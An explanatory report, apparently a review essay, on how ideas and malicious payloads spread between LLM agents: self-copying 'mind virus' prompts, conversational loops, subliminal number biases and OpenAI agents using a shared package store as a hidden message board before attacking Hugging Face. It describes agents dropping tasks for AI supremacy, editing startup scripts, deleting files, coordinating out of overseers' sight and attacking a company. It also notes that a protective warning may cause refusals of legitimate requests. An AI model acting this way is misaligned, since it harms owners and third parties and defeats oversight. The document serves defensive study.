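The researchers compared two network layouts. In the fully connected layout, the seeded agent could message all five others. In the separate layout, it could message only one agent, which then had to pass the idea on to the other four. The idea usually didn't spread that far, partly because the researchers had selected the prompts in the fully connected layout, where the seeded agent could convince every other agent itself.

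In the fully connected layout, the benign ideas spread on nearly every model. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy, but those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. DeepSeek was the only model that did not adopt AI welfare. The researchers attribute this mainly to its limited capabilities, because it didn't write to its memory file, but that doesn't easily explain why it adopted AI supremacy in the same set-up.

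The harmful prompts were all optimised on Gemini 3 Flash, so its weakness to them is unsurprising. The researchers also tried to optimise harmful prompts on Haiku 4.5, but failed every time. Haiku's resistance is therefore more convincing than that of GPT-5.4, which was tested only on prompts developed for another model.

### Whales and machine supremacy

In one run with Haiku 4.5, the seeded agent asked its colleagues about their recent insights in language full of whale imagery, and they answered in the same style. It then proposed a project to map whale sounds, and agents that had not been seeded began sending each other specifications for it. They wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Their final memory files contained project plans and reflections on whales.

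Nothing in this run was dangerous, but the team had stopped doing its assigned work. An owner could lose a day of computing this way without any agent breaking a safety rule.

The AI supremacy run, with Gemini 3 Flash, was more worrying. The seeded agent told the others that their assignments distracted from the "real work" of machine sovereignty, and they dropped their tasks. They wrote manifestos, altered project files and added text to a startup script so that the message would reappear. One agent also sent a command to the cloud service hosting the sandbox. Such an escalation occurred in only 1 of 20 trials, but agents much more often tried to make the idea persist or wrote programs to spread it.

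Some memory files also described disguised network traffic and misleading audit logs. These claims may be role-play, since the agents wrote in a melodramatic science-fiction style. A memory file is not evidence that the events it describes happened.

In runs with harmful ideas, agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. These discussions were sometimes started by the seeded agent and sometimes by agents it had persuaded. An agent that resists an idea may therefore still be at risk from infected colleagues that can edit its files.

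### Chains of agents whose context is wiped

The seeded agent in the coding team could keep trying to persuade its teammates for the whole run, but on a large network two agents might meet only once. To study this case, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a "virus chain", in which agents meet in pairs and lose their context after each session.

Each agent had its own sandbox with an empty MEMORY.md. The first agent's SOUL.md contained only the payload, while the others normally had OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. The software connected the first agent to a clean agent and gave both ten turns, and either could ignore the other. It then wiped their contexts, so the idea survived only if the clean agent had saved it in a file. If a judge model classified that agent as infected, the software connected it to new clean agents at the next hop.

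Following every infected agent would have required exponentially more sessions, so the researchers fixed the number of pairs at each hop, often at 20. If 4 of the 20 clean agents became infected, each of those 4 would meet 5 new clean agents at the next hop. The share infected at each hop is an estimate of *p*, the probability that a contact leads to infection.

A payload can survive a long chain even with a low infection rate, because one infection among the 20 pairs at each hop is enough to continue. With a *p* of only 20%, it would get past any given hop about 99% of the time. The infection rates are therefore a much better measure of the danger than the number of hops.

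### How retelling changes the message

The prompts from the coding experiment did poorly in the chain. AI supremacy and German dominance infected no agents, and the whale idea died out after a few hops. AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance lasted all ten hops. But when the researchers questioned the infected agents on related topics, they found only weak traces of the original idea, and these faded along the chain.

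The researchers then developed new payloads on the chain itself, selecting those whose ideology survived two hops. Some kept most of their content for ten hops, but many did not. An argument for AI rights became a pact between agents to take each other seriously, with no mention of rights. A claim that agents depend on American civilisation became a remark that they depend on Linux and a common type of processor.

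This had two main causes. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, so they merged the new idea with its advice to be helpful and resourceful. They also retold the idea in their own words, usually shortening it and changing it towards something they found more acceptable. If each retelling kept 80% of the content, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would remain after ten retellings.

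Agents kept recruiting others as successfully as before, even as the idea they were spreading became vaguer. Such an outbreak would be useless to an attacker who wants to promote a particular country, but it would still be a nuisance for defenders, and a filter looking for the original message would miss it.

The search eventually produced payloads that stopped the drift by telling each agent to copy part or all of the payload exactly. Each agent then passes on the original text instead of its own understanding of it, so the losses no longer accumulate. The researchers compare such payloads to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its SOUL.md with the payload. Haiku 4.5 agreed less often, so the payloads that worked on it told it to keep the text in additional files.

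The most durable mind viruses are therefore more like Morris II than their name suggests. An agent still has to be persuaded to pass them on, but the text it passes on is fixed, so a filter like the one built for Morris II might detect it.

### Payloads that ask for an action

The researchers also tested four payloads that had agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark files saved through the version-control program Git, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The payloads described these actions as useful and copying the payload as a way to preserve knowledge when the agent's context was wiped.

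All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant. Some infected agents inspected the installation script first and did not run it as instructed, but they still saved the payload and could pass it on. An attempt to develop a payload that stole secrets failed completely on Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

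In longer runs, all four payloads reached the twentieth hop, and some had changed on the way. The researchers tested each surviving version of three of the payloads on 50 new agents. For the cryptocurrency and installation payloads, some altered versions infected more agents than the original. The researchers see this as natural selection, since only versions that infect an agent reach the next hop.

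The result is suggestive but not conclusive. With 50 trials and a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the best of several versions tends to look better than it is. The researchers also deleted every file except SOUL.md between hops, which made changes easier to follow but removed other material that might have diluted the payload.

### Why the identity file matters

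Most infected agents (88%) saved the payload in SOUL.md, and therefore in their system prompt. The others saved it elsewhere, and they were much worse at spreading it:

| Where the infected agent carries the payload | Infection succeeds | Infected agent fails to pass it on | Target does not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The difference comes mainly from whether the agent raises the subject at all. Agents with the payload in SOUL.md made a proper attempt 77% of the time, compared with about 31% for the others. These attempts succeeded 71% and 55% of the time, respectively. An agent that starts without the payload in its system prompt often overlooks the file or dismisses its contents.

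Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They instructed an agent to pursue a harmful goal that it couldn't yet act on, then tested whether a later, normal agent would inherit the goal and carry it out. The later agent did so in 71% of runs in one comparison, where the harness loaded the first agent's memory into the second agent's context. Without the memory tool, the first agent still wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but the later agent carried it out in only 11% of runs. No agent had to persuade another in conversation, so the study doesn't replicate the virus chain. Several of the researchers are also connected with Anthropic.

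At the rates from the virus chain, the 1/*p* threshold is about 1.8 contacts (1/0.55) for an agent with the payload in SOUL.md and about 5.9 (1/0.17) for an agent with it in another file. With that many contacts, an agent infects one other on average.

Agents infected by a file carrier may save the payload in SOUL.md, so the threshold for an outbreak is lower than 5.9 contacts per agent. If 88% of newly infected agents do so regardless of who infected them, the average *p* is 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, or about 0.50, and an outbreak needs about two contacts per agent. If harnesses prevented agents from editing SOUL.md, and infected agents used other files with *p* still at 0.17, the threshold would roughly triple to 5.9.

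These thresholds are far too low to apply to existing networks. The researchers used the best payloads the search found and tested them mainly on the models used to develop them. Each contact was a private conversation in which each agent took up to ten turns, and the agent receiving the payload usually had no other task. A payload has much less chance of spreading to an agent that only glances at it in a forum post.

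The formula also treats contacts as independent, so hearing an idea from a fifth agent has the same effect as hearing it from the first. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) instead found an S-shaped adoption curve, typical of what network scientists call complex contagion. A little social pressure has little effect, but the chance of adoption rises steeply once enough peers hold the belief. A *p* measured in one-to-one meetings could therefore be too low for a group where several infected agents say the same thing. The study also found that beliefs spread further in tightly clustered networks, and that removing an established belief was harder than preventing it.

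### What made agents more or less susceptible

The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to action payloads. Even the first agent, which had the payload in its own SOUL.md, refused to spread it, deleted it and warned its partner. The researchers also failed to develop payloads that worked specifically against Sonnet 4.6, even with harmless content, because the model objected to self-replication itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was nearly empty.

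GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, even though the payloads had been optimised on Haiku. Capability alone is therefore a poor guide to which models an idea will infect. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, so resistance to one sort of content may not carry over to another.

Agents with a nearly empty SOUL.md were easier to infect than those with OpenClaw's default text. A detailed personality did not always protect an agent, since one playing a pirate still adopted the installation payload, in pirate language.

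Agents with coding tasks spread payloads less, mainly because the tasks distracted them. An infected agent would start up, find its project files and not mention the payload to its partner. This slows an outbreak, but the payload remains in the agent's files and could spread when the agent is less busy.

Telling agents that they had joined a social network for agents also reduced infection substantially, even though they still talked in pairs. The framing made them more suspicious of what their partners told them. This may help explain why agents on Moltbook responded so little to other agents' explicit attempts to spread messages.

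### A short warning against self-spreading ideas

The most effective protection was a paragraph added to the end of SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass the request on. The researchers used a model's first draft without refining it. With this warning, the action payloads stopped spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the payload from its own SOUL.md.

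Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to develop payloads that could get past the warning on Haiku 4.5. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to tell others about it. The researchers think the warning works because every successful payload they found had to include an open request to pass it on, and the warning describes exactly that request. Payloads that hid the request better were also less likely to be passed on.

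This is good evidence, but it comes from one model and one search method. The same method had failed to find a working file-deletion payload for Haiku 4.5, but the researchers later found one by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refine payloads step by step. A better search might also get past the warning. The researchers acknowledge that a jailbreak could make a model ignore the warning, although they expect small changes to it would defeat most such attempts.

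Owners' safety rules were much less effective against ClawWorm, which still succeeded in 37% of trials under the strictest rules. The two results come from different models and harnesses, so they can't be compared directly. But ClawWorm also spreads only if each agent passes it on, so a warning about requests to do that would be worth testing.

The warning may also make agents refuse legitimate requests. A manager who asks an agent to update a file and tell the rest of the team, for example, is also asking it to do something and pass it on. One warned agent refused a request and then apologised in case it had been a genuine systems test. The researchers measured how well the warning prevented infection, but not how often it caused agents to refuse legitimate requests, which was the main drawback of the defences in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*.

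*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* gives some independent support for the general approach. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could move it anywhere between readily accepting what its peers said and never accepting it. An agent that never accepts what its peers say is safe from mind viruses, but its peers also can't correct its mistakes.

### Failure on a simulated forum

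The researchers built Clawstagram, a local imitation of Moltbook, to test how a payload spreads on a forum without putting the real one at risk. Six agents first filled it with posts and comments. A clean agent then joined and read the site, where the newest post contained a payload. If the agent saved the payload in its files, the software wiped the agent's context, moved the clock forward two hours and let it visit again. The chain continued only if the agent then wrote a post that infected the next reader.

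Long searches on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found posts that could infect the first reader, but none that went on to infect a second. Giving agents an empty SOUL.md or replacing the advertisement with a harmless message didn't change this. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and their attention was divided among other posts. When an infected agent wrote its own post, it mixed the payload with the site's philosophical discussions until little of the payload was left.

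One partial exception combined persuasion with ordinary malicious software. If an agent agreed to run an installation script, the script overwrote the agent's SOUL.md, so the payload no longer depended on the agent copying it faithfully. This method completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, but did not work on Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops. The method resembles Crustafarianism's installation command on Moltbook.

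The researchers argue that spread should be even harder on the real Moltbook, because their simulation placed the payload where the agent was sure to see it. That is plausible, and their search of the Moltbook archive also found no sustained spread. But the simulation also made spread harder in some ways. For example, returning agents recognised the same few names and may have seen little point in repeating the message to them.

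A payload that fails in all of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a forum post would infect about one in seven new readers on average. A rate that high is unlikely because so many different payloads failed, but small trials can't rule out much lower rates, which would still be enough for a post with hundreds of readers to infect one of them.

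### The "viral persona"

Many of the evolved payloads used similar language, whatever they promoted. They referred to resonance and echoes, described agents as nodes in a network, and repeatedly mentioned consciousness and the survival of memory. Infected agents often picked up the same style, which Papadopoulos and colleagues call a "viral persona".

It could have emerged because such language helps an idea spread, in which case selection should have made it more common. To test this, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new payloads without any selection. They also repeated this with a reworded request that left out most references to memory loss and identity files. The table gives the share of payloads in which a model found each theme:

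| Theme | No selection, original request | No selection, reworded request | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, frequencies | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Agents as nodes to align | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

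Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came largely from the model that wrote the payloads. Talk of convergence became rarer after selection. Rewording the request also reduced references to consciousness and persistence from 96% to 53%. Most of the other models the researchers tried produced similar themes, but Llama 3.3 rarely did, and nobody yet knows why.

The mystical style still seems to help a little. When the researchers rewrote payloads without it, harmful ideologies usually spread less well, perhaps because the style had made them sound less objectionable. The rewriting had a smaller effect on benign ideologies and no consistent effect on action payloads, one of which did much better on Haiku 4.5 than the original. Payloads developed from scratch without the themes could also spread well.

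The researchers looked for a mechanism inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They calculated the average difference between each model's internal activity when given payloads in the viral style and when given payloads in plain language. Adding this difference to a model's activity made the model more likely to message another agent when asked what it wanted to do. Models may therefore associate the style with sharing. But the viral-style payloads may also have urged sharing more strongly, which would produce the same result.

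Similar language has turned up elsewhere, including in long conversations between copies of one model. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas that persisted with their users' help and sometimes guided users to set them up on another company's model. Lopez argues that the persona is what acts, and that the model is more like its substrate. In the experiments on the viral persona, several models independently produced the same style when asked for a self-spreading idea, so the shared style is weak evidence of a common origin. The experiments don't settle whether Lopez is right about what acts.

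### Why the researchers call the risk limited

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, partly because developing a payload is relatively expensive and may fail, or work on only some models. The expense seems a weak obstacle, since fourteen generations of nine payloads, each tested in six conversations, come to 756 short conversations between fairly cheap models, which a determined attacker could afford. The uncertain result and the difficulty of affecting agents that run on many different models are probably better protection.

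They also point out that attackers usually have easier options, both on open forums and elsewhere. When a team of agents shares one computer, for example, compromising a single agent already gives the attacker access to the machine. This is a good reason to expect few mind viruses at present, but it depends on how people connect their agents, not on how well the agents resist them.

Another reason is that harmful mind viruses resemble jailbreaks, so training against jailbreaks should weaken them. The results on ideologies support this, since Haiku 4.5 resisted all the harmful ones. The results on action payloads support it less, because Haiku 4.5 deleted files when the payloads made the deletion look like routine cleaning. A model trained to refuse requests that sound harmful may not recognise a harmful one that sounds helpful.

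A short warning gives strong protection, but only to agents that have it. Almost no published OpenClaw configurations use sandboxing, which suggests that most owners leave default settings alone. The warning would therefore do the most good if harness developers included it by default.

The researchers expect the risk to grow as companies use more specialised agents, some of which an attacker could reach only through a chain of other agents. A payload that spreads between many separate networks would also be hard to remove, because a few infected agents could reinfect the rest after a clean-up. The researchers also suggest that ideas might spread through training data, if later models learn from text written by infected agents. How quickly these risks become a problem will depend partly on whether newer models improve more at persuading or at resisting persuasion.

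The paper attracted a lot of attention. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic发布论文预警，智能体悄悄聊天就能传播病毒*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes Elon Musk as saying that such spread is unavoidable. The experiments don't support that, given how well Sonnet 4.6 and the warned agents resisted. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The most useful replication would test the warning on other models, in long-running teams where agents have real work to do and legitimate messages to pass on.

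## Loops in which agents reinforce each other's output

Agents can lead each other astray without an attacker, whereas someone has to write the first version of a mind virus. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a tendency too slight to notice in a single message can build up as successive agents add to it.

Suppose a theme takes up 2% of an opening message, and each reply increases its share by a tenth. After 30 replies, it takes up about 35% (0.02 × 1.1³⁰). If each reply reduced its share by a tenth instead, it would shrink to less than 0.1%. As with the reproduction number R of a disease, the outcome depends on whether the growth factor is above or below 1, and nobody could tell 1.1 from 0.9 by reading one reply. People eventually get bored, disagree or leave, but agents stop only if their model or harness makes them.

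### Exchanges that don't end

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study led from Northeastern University, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, Discord channels and their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

The work on loops began with a false alarm. The owner of two agents panicked and shut one down because they seemed to be answering each other endlessly. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, with someone other than the owner giving the instructions.

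They first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. Next, they asked it to write the time into a file and monitor the same file, so that every check would change what it was checking. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake correctly but did not step in, and Flux recovered after about six minutes.

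On the fourth attempt, the researchers produced the loop by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for working together and wrote it up as a skill, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost 60 cents. The bill can be much higher if the harness sends the model the whole conversation before every reply. With 100 messages of 600 tokens each, the agents would write 60,000 tokens but read about 3 million. The instructions also required a new question every time and gave no stopping point, so the loop was not spontaneous. The first task had a stopping point, which Ash found. The background programs from the second attempt may be the greater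 nuisance in practice, because they keep running after the chat ends.

Agents that read each other's messages can also correct each other. A researcher asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Although nobody had told the agents to compare their experiences, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them. Mira agreed to refuse the researcher's requests of this kind in future.

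This exchange made Mira safer because Doug was right, but a mistaken warning might have persuaded Mira too. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed that a named man was dangerous and told Ash to warn others. Ash emailed the false warning to its entire mailing list.

### Copies of Claude in conversation

A conversation can also drift towards a subject that nobody chose. In May 2025, Anthropic reported an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Anthropic had run 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages representing silence.

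Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. People sometimes confuse how often conversations reached the spiritual state with how often they turned to consciousness. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives about 100% for the spiritual state, but that figure fits the talk of consciousness better. The averages in the system card also need some care, because one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis, about nine-tenths of all those in the 200 conversations.

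Copies that could end the conversation did so after about 7 turns, typically after they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other but before any spiritual exchange. The drift toward spiritual exchanges also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the models in those tests had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to Claude's character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie" with a slight bias towards such subjects. When Claude talks to a copy of itself, the bias accumulates, as it does when an image model repeatedly redraws its own picture. Jake Eaton likewise describes "some sort of feedback loop" in *Claude Finds God*, his interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish.

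The set-up could also explain much of it. What it is like to be an AI is an obvious subject for two AI systems with nothing else to do, and a polite model that can't end the conversation may just keep agreeing more warmly. The early endings support this explanation, but the 13% of safety tests suggests that it is incomplete.

A third possibility is that the conversations reflect something Claude values or even experiences. Anthropic reported them as part of its research on model welfare. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described the states as positive and joyous, if it has experiences at all. This is weak evidence, because a model biased towards spiritual language would probably praise the transcripts anyway.

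Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a larger version of the experiment. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an outside summary, Anthropic ran 200 conversations with each of seven models. The summary gives these results for five of them:

| Model | Most common subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
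| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

*Section 7* of the summary also reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, rather than in emojis or bliss. Opus 4's apparent fall from 90–100% to 35% may reflect a change in counting. The earlier figure included every conversation that explored consciousness or existence, while the later one seems to count each conversation only by its main subject.

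The later results favour the explanation based on character, because the models all had the same set-up but settled on different subjects. A model's developer can therefore change the subject a conversation settles on without stopping it from looping. Opus 4's spiritual language also resembles the "viral persona" that Papadopoulos and colleagues found in their evolved payloads.

Something similar could happen on a forum where many agents run on the same few models, since a thread there is partly a conversation between copies of the same model. Most threads on Moltbook were too short for this to happen, but an agent that reads other agents' posts every day and writes its own could still drift without joining a long thread.

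### Conventions and the agents that overturn them

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies how groups of agents settle on a convention. The agents play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. The software pairs agents at random and asks both to pick a name, in this case a letter, from a list. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees the results of its last five games, but the prompt doesn't mention a wider group, so the agent has no reason to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

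Groups of 24 agents settled on one letter out of ten, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also agreed, at a similar speed. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama.

Some letters won more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the reason was simple: groups settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had shown no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 and a choice between Q and M:

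| Game | Chance that an agent picks M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% (no significant preference) |
| Second | 48.7% (no significant preference) |
| Third | 56.3% |

After a successful first game, agents nearly always kept their letter, and after a failure they nearly always switched. This treated both letters alike, so the second game remained balanced. After two failures, however, agents favored M. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in the third game. From then on, they encountered M more often in successful games and kept using it, which made their partners more likely to succeed with it too.

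Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias, but the individual agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. After certain histories, each agent leans towards M. A developer who tests a model with isolated prompts could miss this bias, while testing single agents with realistic histories might reveal it before anyone puts them in a group.

The researchers then added committed agents, which always played the other letter, to groups that had already settled on one. With enough of them, the whole group switched. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point of about 25%. For the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where one committed agent was enough. These agents remembered only three games instead of five, which may have made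 them easier to sway. At the other extreme, Llama 2 groups could require a committed majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

In the game, the choice between two letters affects only the score, which rewards agreement. Agents on a forum have no such reward, and their owners' instructions may conflict with what the group does. The game is closer to a team of coding agents that must use the same file formats and procedures. For such a team, the results show that an honest majority may not protect a convention from an attacker who controls a few agents.

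### Preferences carried by a number

Subliminal learning is harder to detect than the loops above, where a person could read the messages and see what the agents were converging on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the transfer of a trait through training data that looks meaningless. For example, a model prompted to prefer cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers picks up the preference.

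Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether agents could pass on preferences in a similar way through conversation, without training. They told an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to favour a three-digit number and measured how this changed its favourite animal, repeating the test for every number from 000 to 999. Favouring 613, for instance, made the model more likely to choose the lion, for no obvious reason.

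The researchers then put a number of this kind in the system prompt of the first of six agents and told that agent to spread its preference for the number. Each agent talked only to the next one in the chain. Afterwards, the researchers asked all six for their favourite animal. They discarded the few runs, fewer than 1%, in which a message had mentioned the target animal. These are the results for the lion:

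| Increase in answers naming the lion | First agent | Sixth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten selected numbers, compared with no conversation | 427 times | 3.1 times |
| Strongest number, compared with no conversation | 1,386 times | 9.4 times |
| Average of ten selected numbers, compared with random numbers | 20 times | 2.1 times |
| Strongest number, compared with random numbers | 66 times | 6.3 times |

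The increases in the first two rows look large mainly because the model almost never chose the lion initially. No rate can exceed 100%, so a 1,386-fold increase implies a starting rate of at most 0.07%. Even with the strongest number, the sixth agent therefore named the lion in fewer than one answer in a hundred. A conversation about any number can change the answers, so random numbers are the better comparison. Compared with random numbers, the effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

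Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that affected accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, "deceitful" numbers led to lower scores than "truthful" ones, by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. But with either kind of number, scores were 4 to 8 points below the model's normal 78.7%, so the conversation itself lowered accuracy far more than the hidden bias did. The researchers didn't test random numbers here, so it's unclear whether the deceitful numbers did harm or the truthful ones helped.

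An attacker would need to know which numbers work on a particular model, since the associations differ between models. Agents running on another model might repeat the number without picking up the preference. In the experiments, the attacker also controlled the first agent's system prompt. The researchers suspect that an ordinary prompt injection would work too, but they haven't tested it. The link to the lion is hidden, but the agents recommend 613 to each other openly, so someone reading the messages could notice their odd enthusiasm for the number without knowing its effect.

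The same-model condition seems less strict when the transfer happens through training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for trees and colours could pass between Pythia and OLMo, two separate families of small models, through number sequences. Agents' posts could therefore influence later models trained on them, but the result doesn't show that a preference can pass from one model to another in conversation.

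*Thought Virus* was originally subtitled "Viral Misalignment". A later version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML changed the subtitle to "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits the results better because the effect weakened along the chain of agents. A worm that copies itself exactly, by contrast, can be as strong at the fifth hop as at the first.

### Ten posts and one piece of evidence

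Agents can also reinforce each other's confidence in a claim. Suppose an agent is deciding whether an add-on is safe and finds ten posts saying that it is. How much each post should count depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the post if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The agent starts with some odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the ratio for each piece of evidence:

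new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₀.

If the agent starts with even odds that the add-on is safe and gives each of the ten posts a likelihood ratio of 2, it ends with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

But the calculation is valid only if the posts are independent, apart from their connection to the truth of the claim. Suppose the first author tested the add-on and the other nine agents repeated the result without checking. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each of their posts has a ratio of 1. The evidence then supports odds of only 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the add-on is safe. If the agent had started at 100 to 1 against, treating the ten posts as independent would move it to about 10 to 1 in favour, when the correct odds would still be 50 to 1 against.

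Occasional checking adds little evidence. Suppose each of the nine agents has a one in ten chance of testing the add-on before posting, with a test that always passes a safe add-on and passes an unsafe one half the time. Every agent that doesn't test it repeats the claim. The likelihood ratio of each repeated post is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and all ten posts together support odds of about 3.2 to 1 that the add-on is safe.

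Two agents are enough to produce the same error. If they start with even odds on a claim, take turns agreeing, and double their odds each time the other agrees, both will reach 1,024 to 1 after ten replies each. If one of them then saves a note that "several agents confirmed" the claim, the note won't show that all the confirmations came from one test.

Agents that have never read each other's posts can also share an error if they run on the same model or rely on the same source. OpenAI's agents came to share a false belief on the message board used in the attack on Hugging Face, and *Agents of Chaos* describes a smaller, simpler case. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the email as a trick. They then asked for confirmation on Discord,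 and the owner's account replied that he was the real owner.

Doug and Mira, the two agents, were right to reject the email, but they checked whether the Discord account had been stolen by sending a message to that same account. They took the reply as proof that it was safe. An impostor in control of the account would have written much the same thing, so the reply was almost no evidence either way. One agent also counted the other's agreement as "good redundancy", although both were relying on the same account. Shapira and colleagues call this echo-chamber reinforcement.

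## The message board used in the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents came to share a false belief. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and intended each agent to work alone. The agents found a place to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote before acting. OpenAI published its own account the same day, 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter summary,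 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### How the agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each requires the agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the flaw the task specifies. An agent given one of these tasks can't succeed honestly, and some agents had enough budget to keep trying for days.

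From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. They could install software from a shared package store, Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible. It had noticed it could create folders in the store, so it made one whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents that were also searching the store soon worked out how to answer. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

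| Time | Agents that had joined | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of 13 July | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

Unlike a worm, the board could grow without its readers passing anything on, because every agent that looked in the same part of the store could read the first message. Some of the growth also came from OpenAI, which launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Still, only a small minority of the agents used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000, for example, the share was 6%.

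Another of the agents' message boards had appeared in the same store about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. OpenAI's technical report traces the habit of leaving notes back to 12 May, when an agent in training left one asking for a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding such notes.

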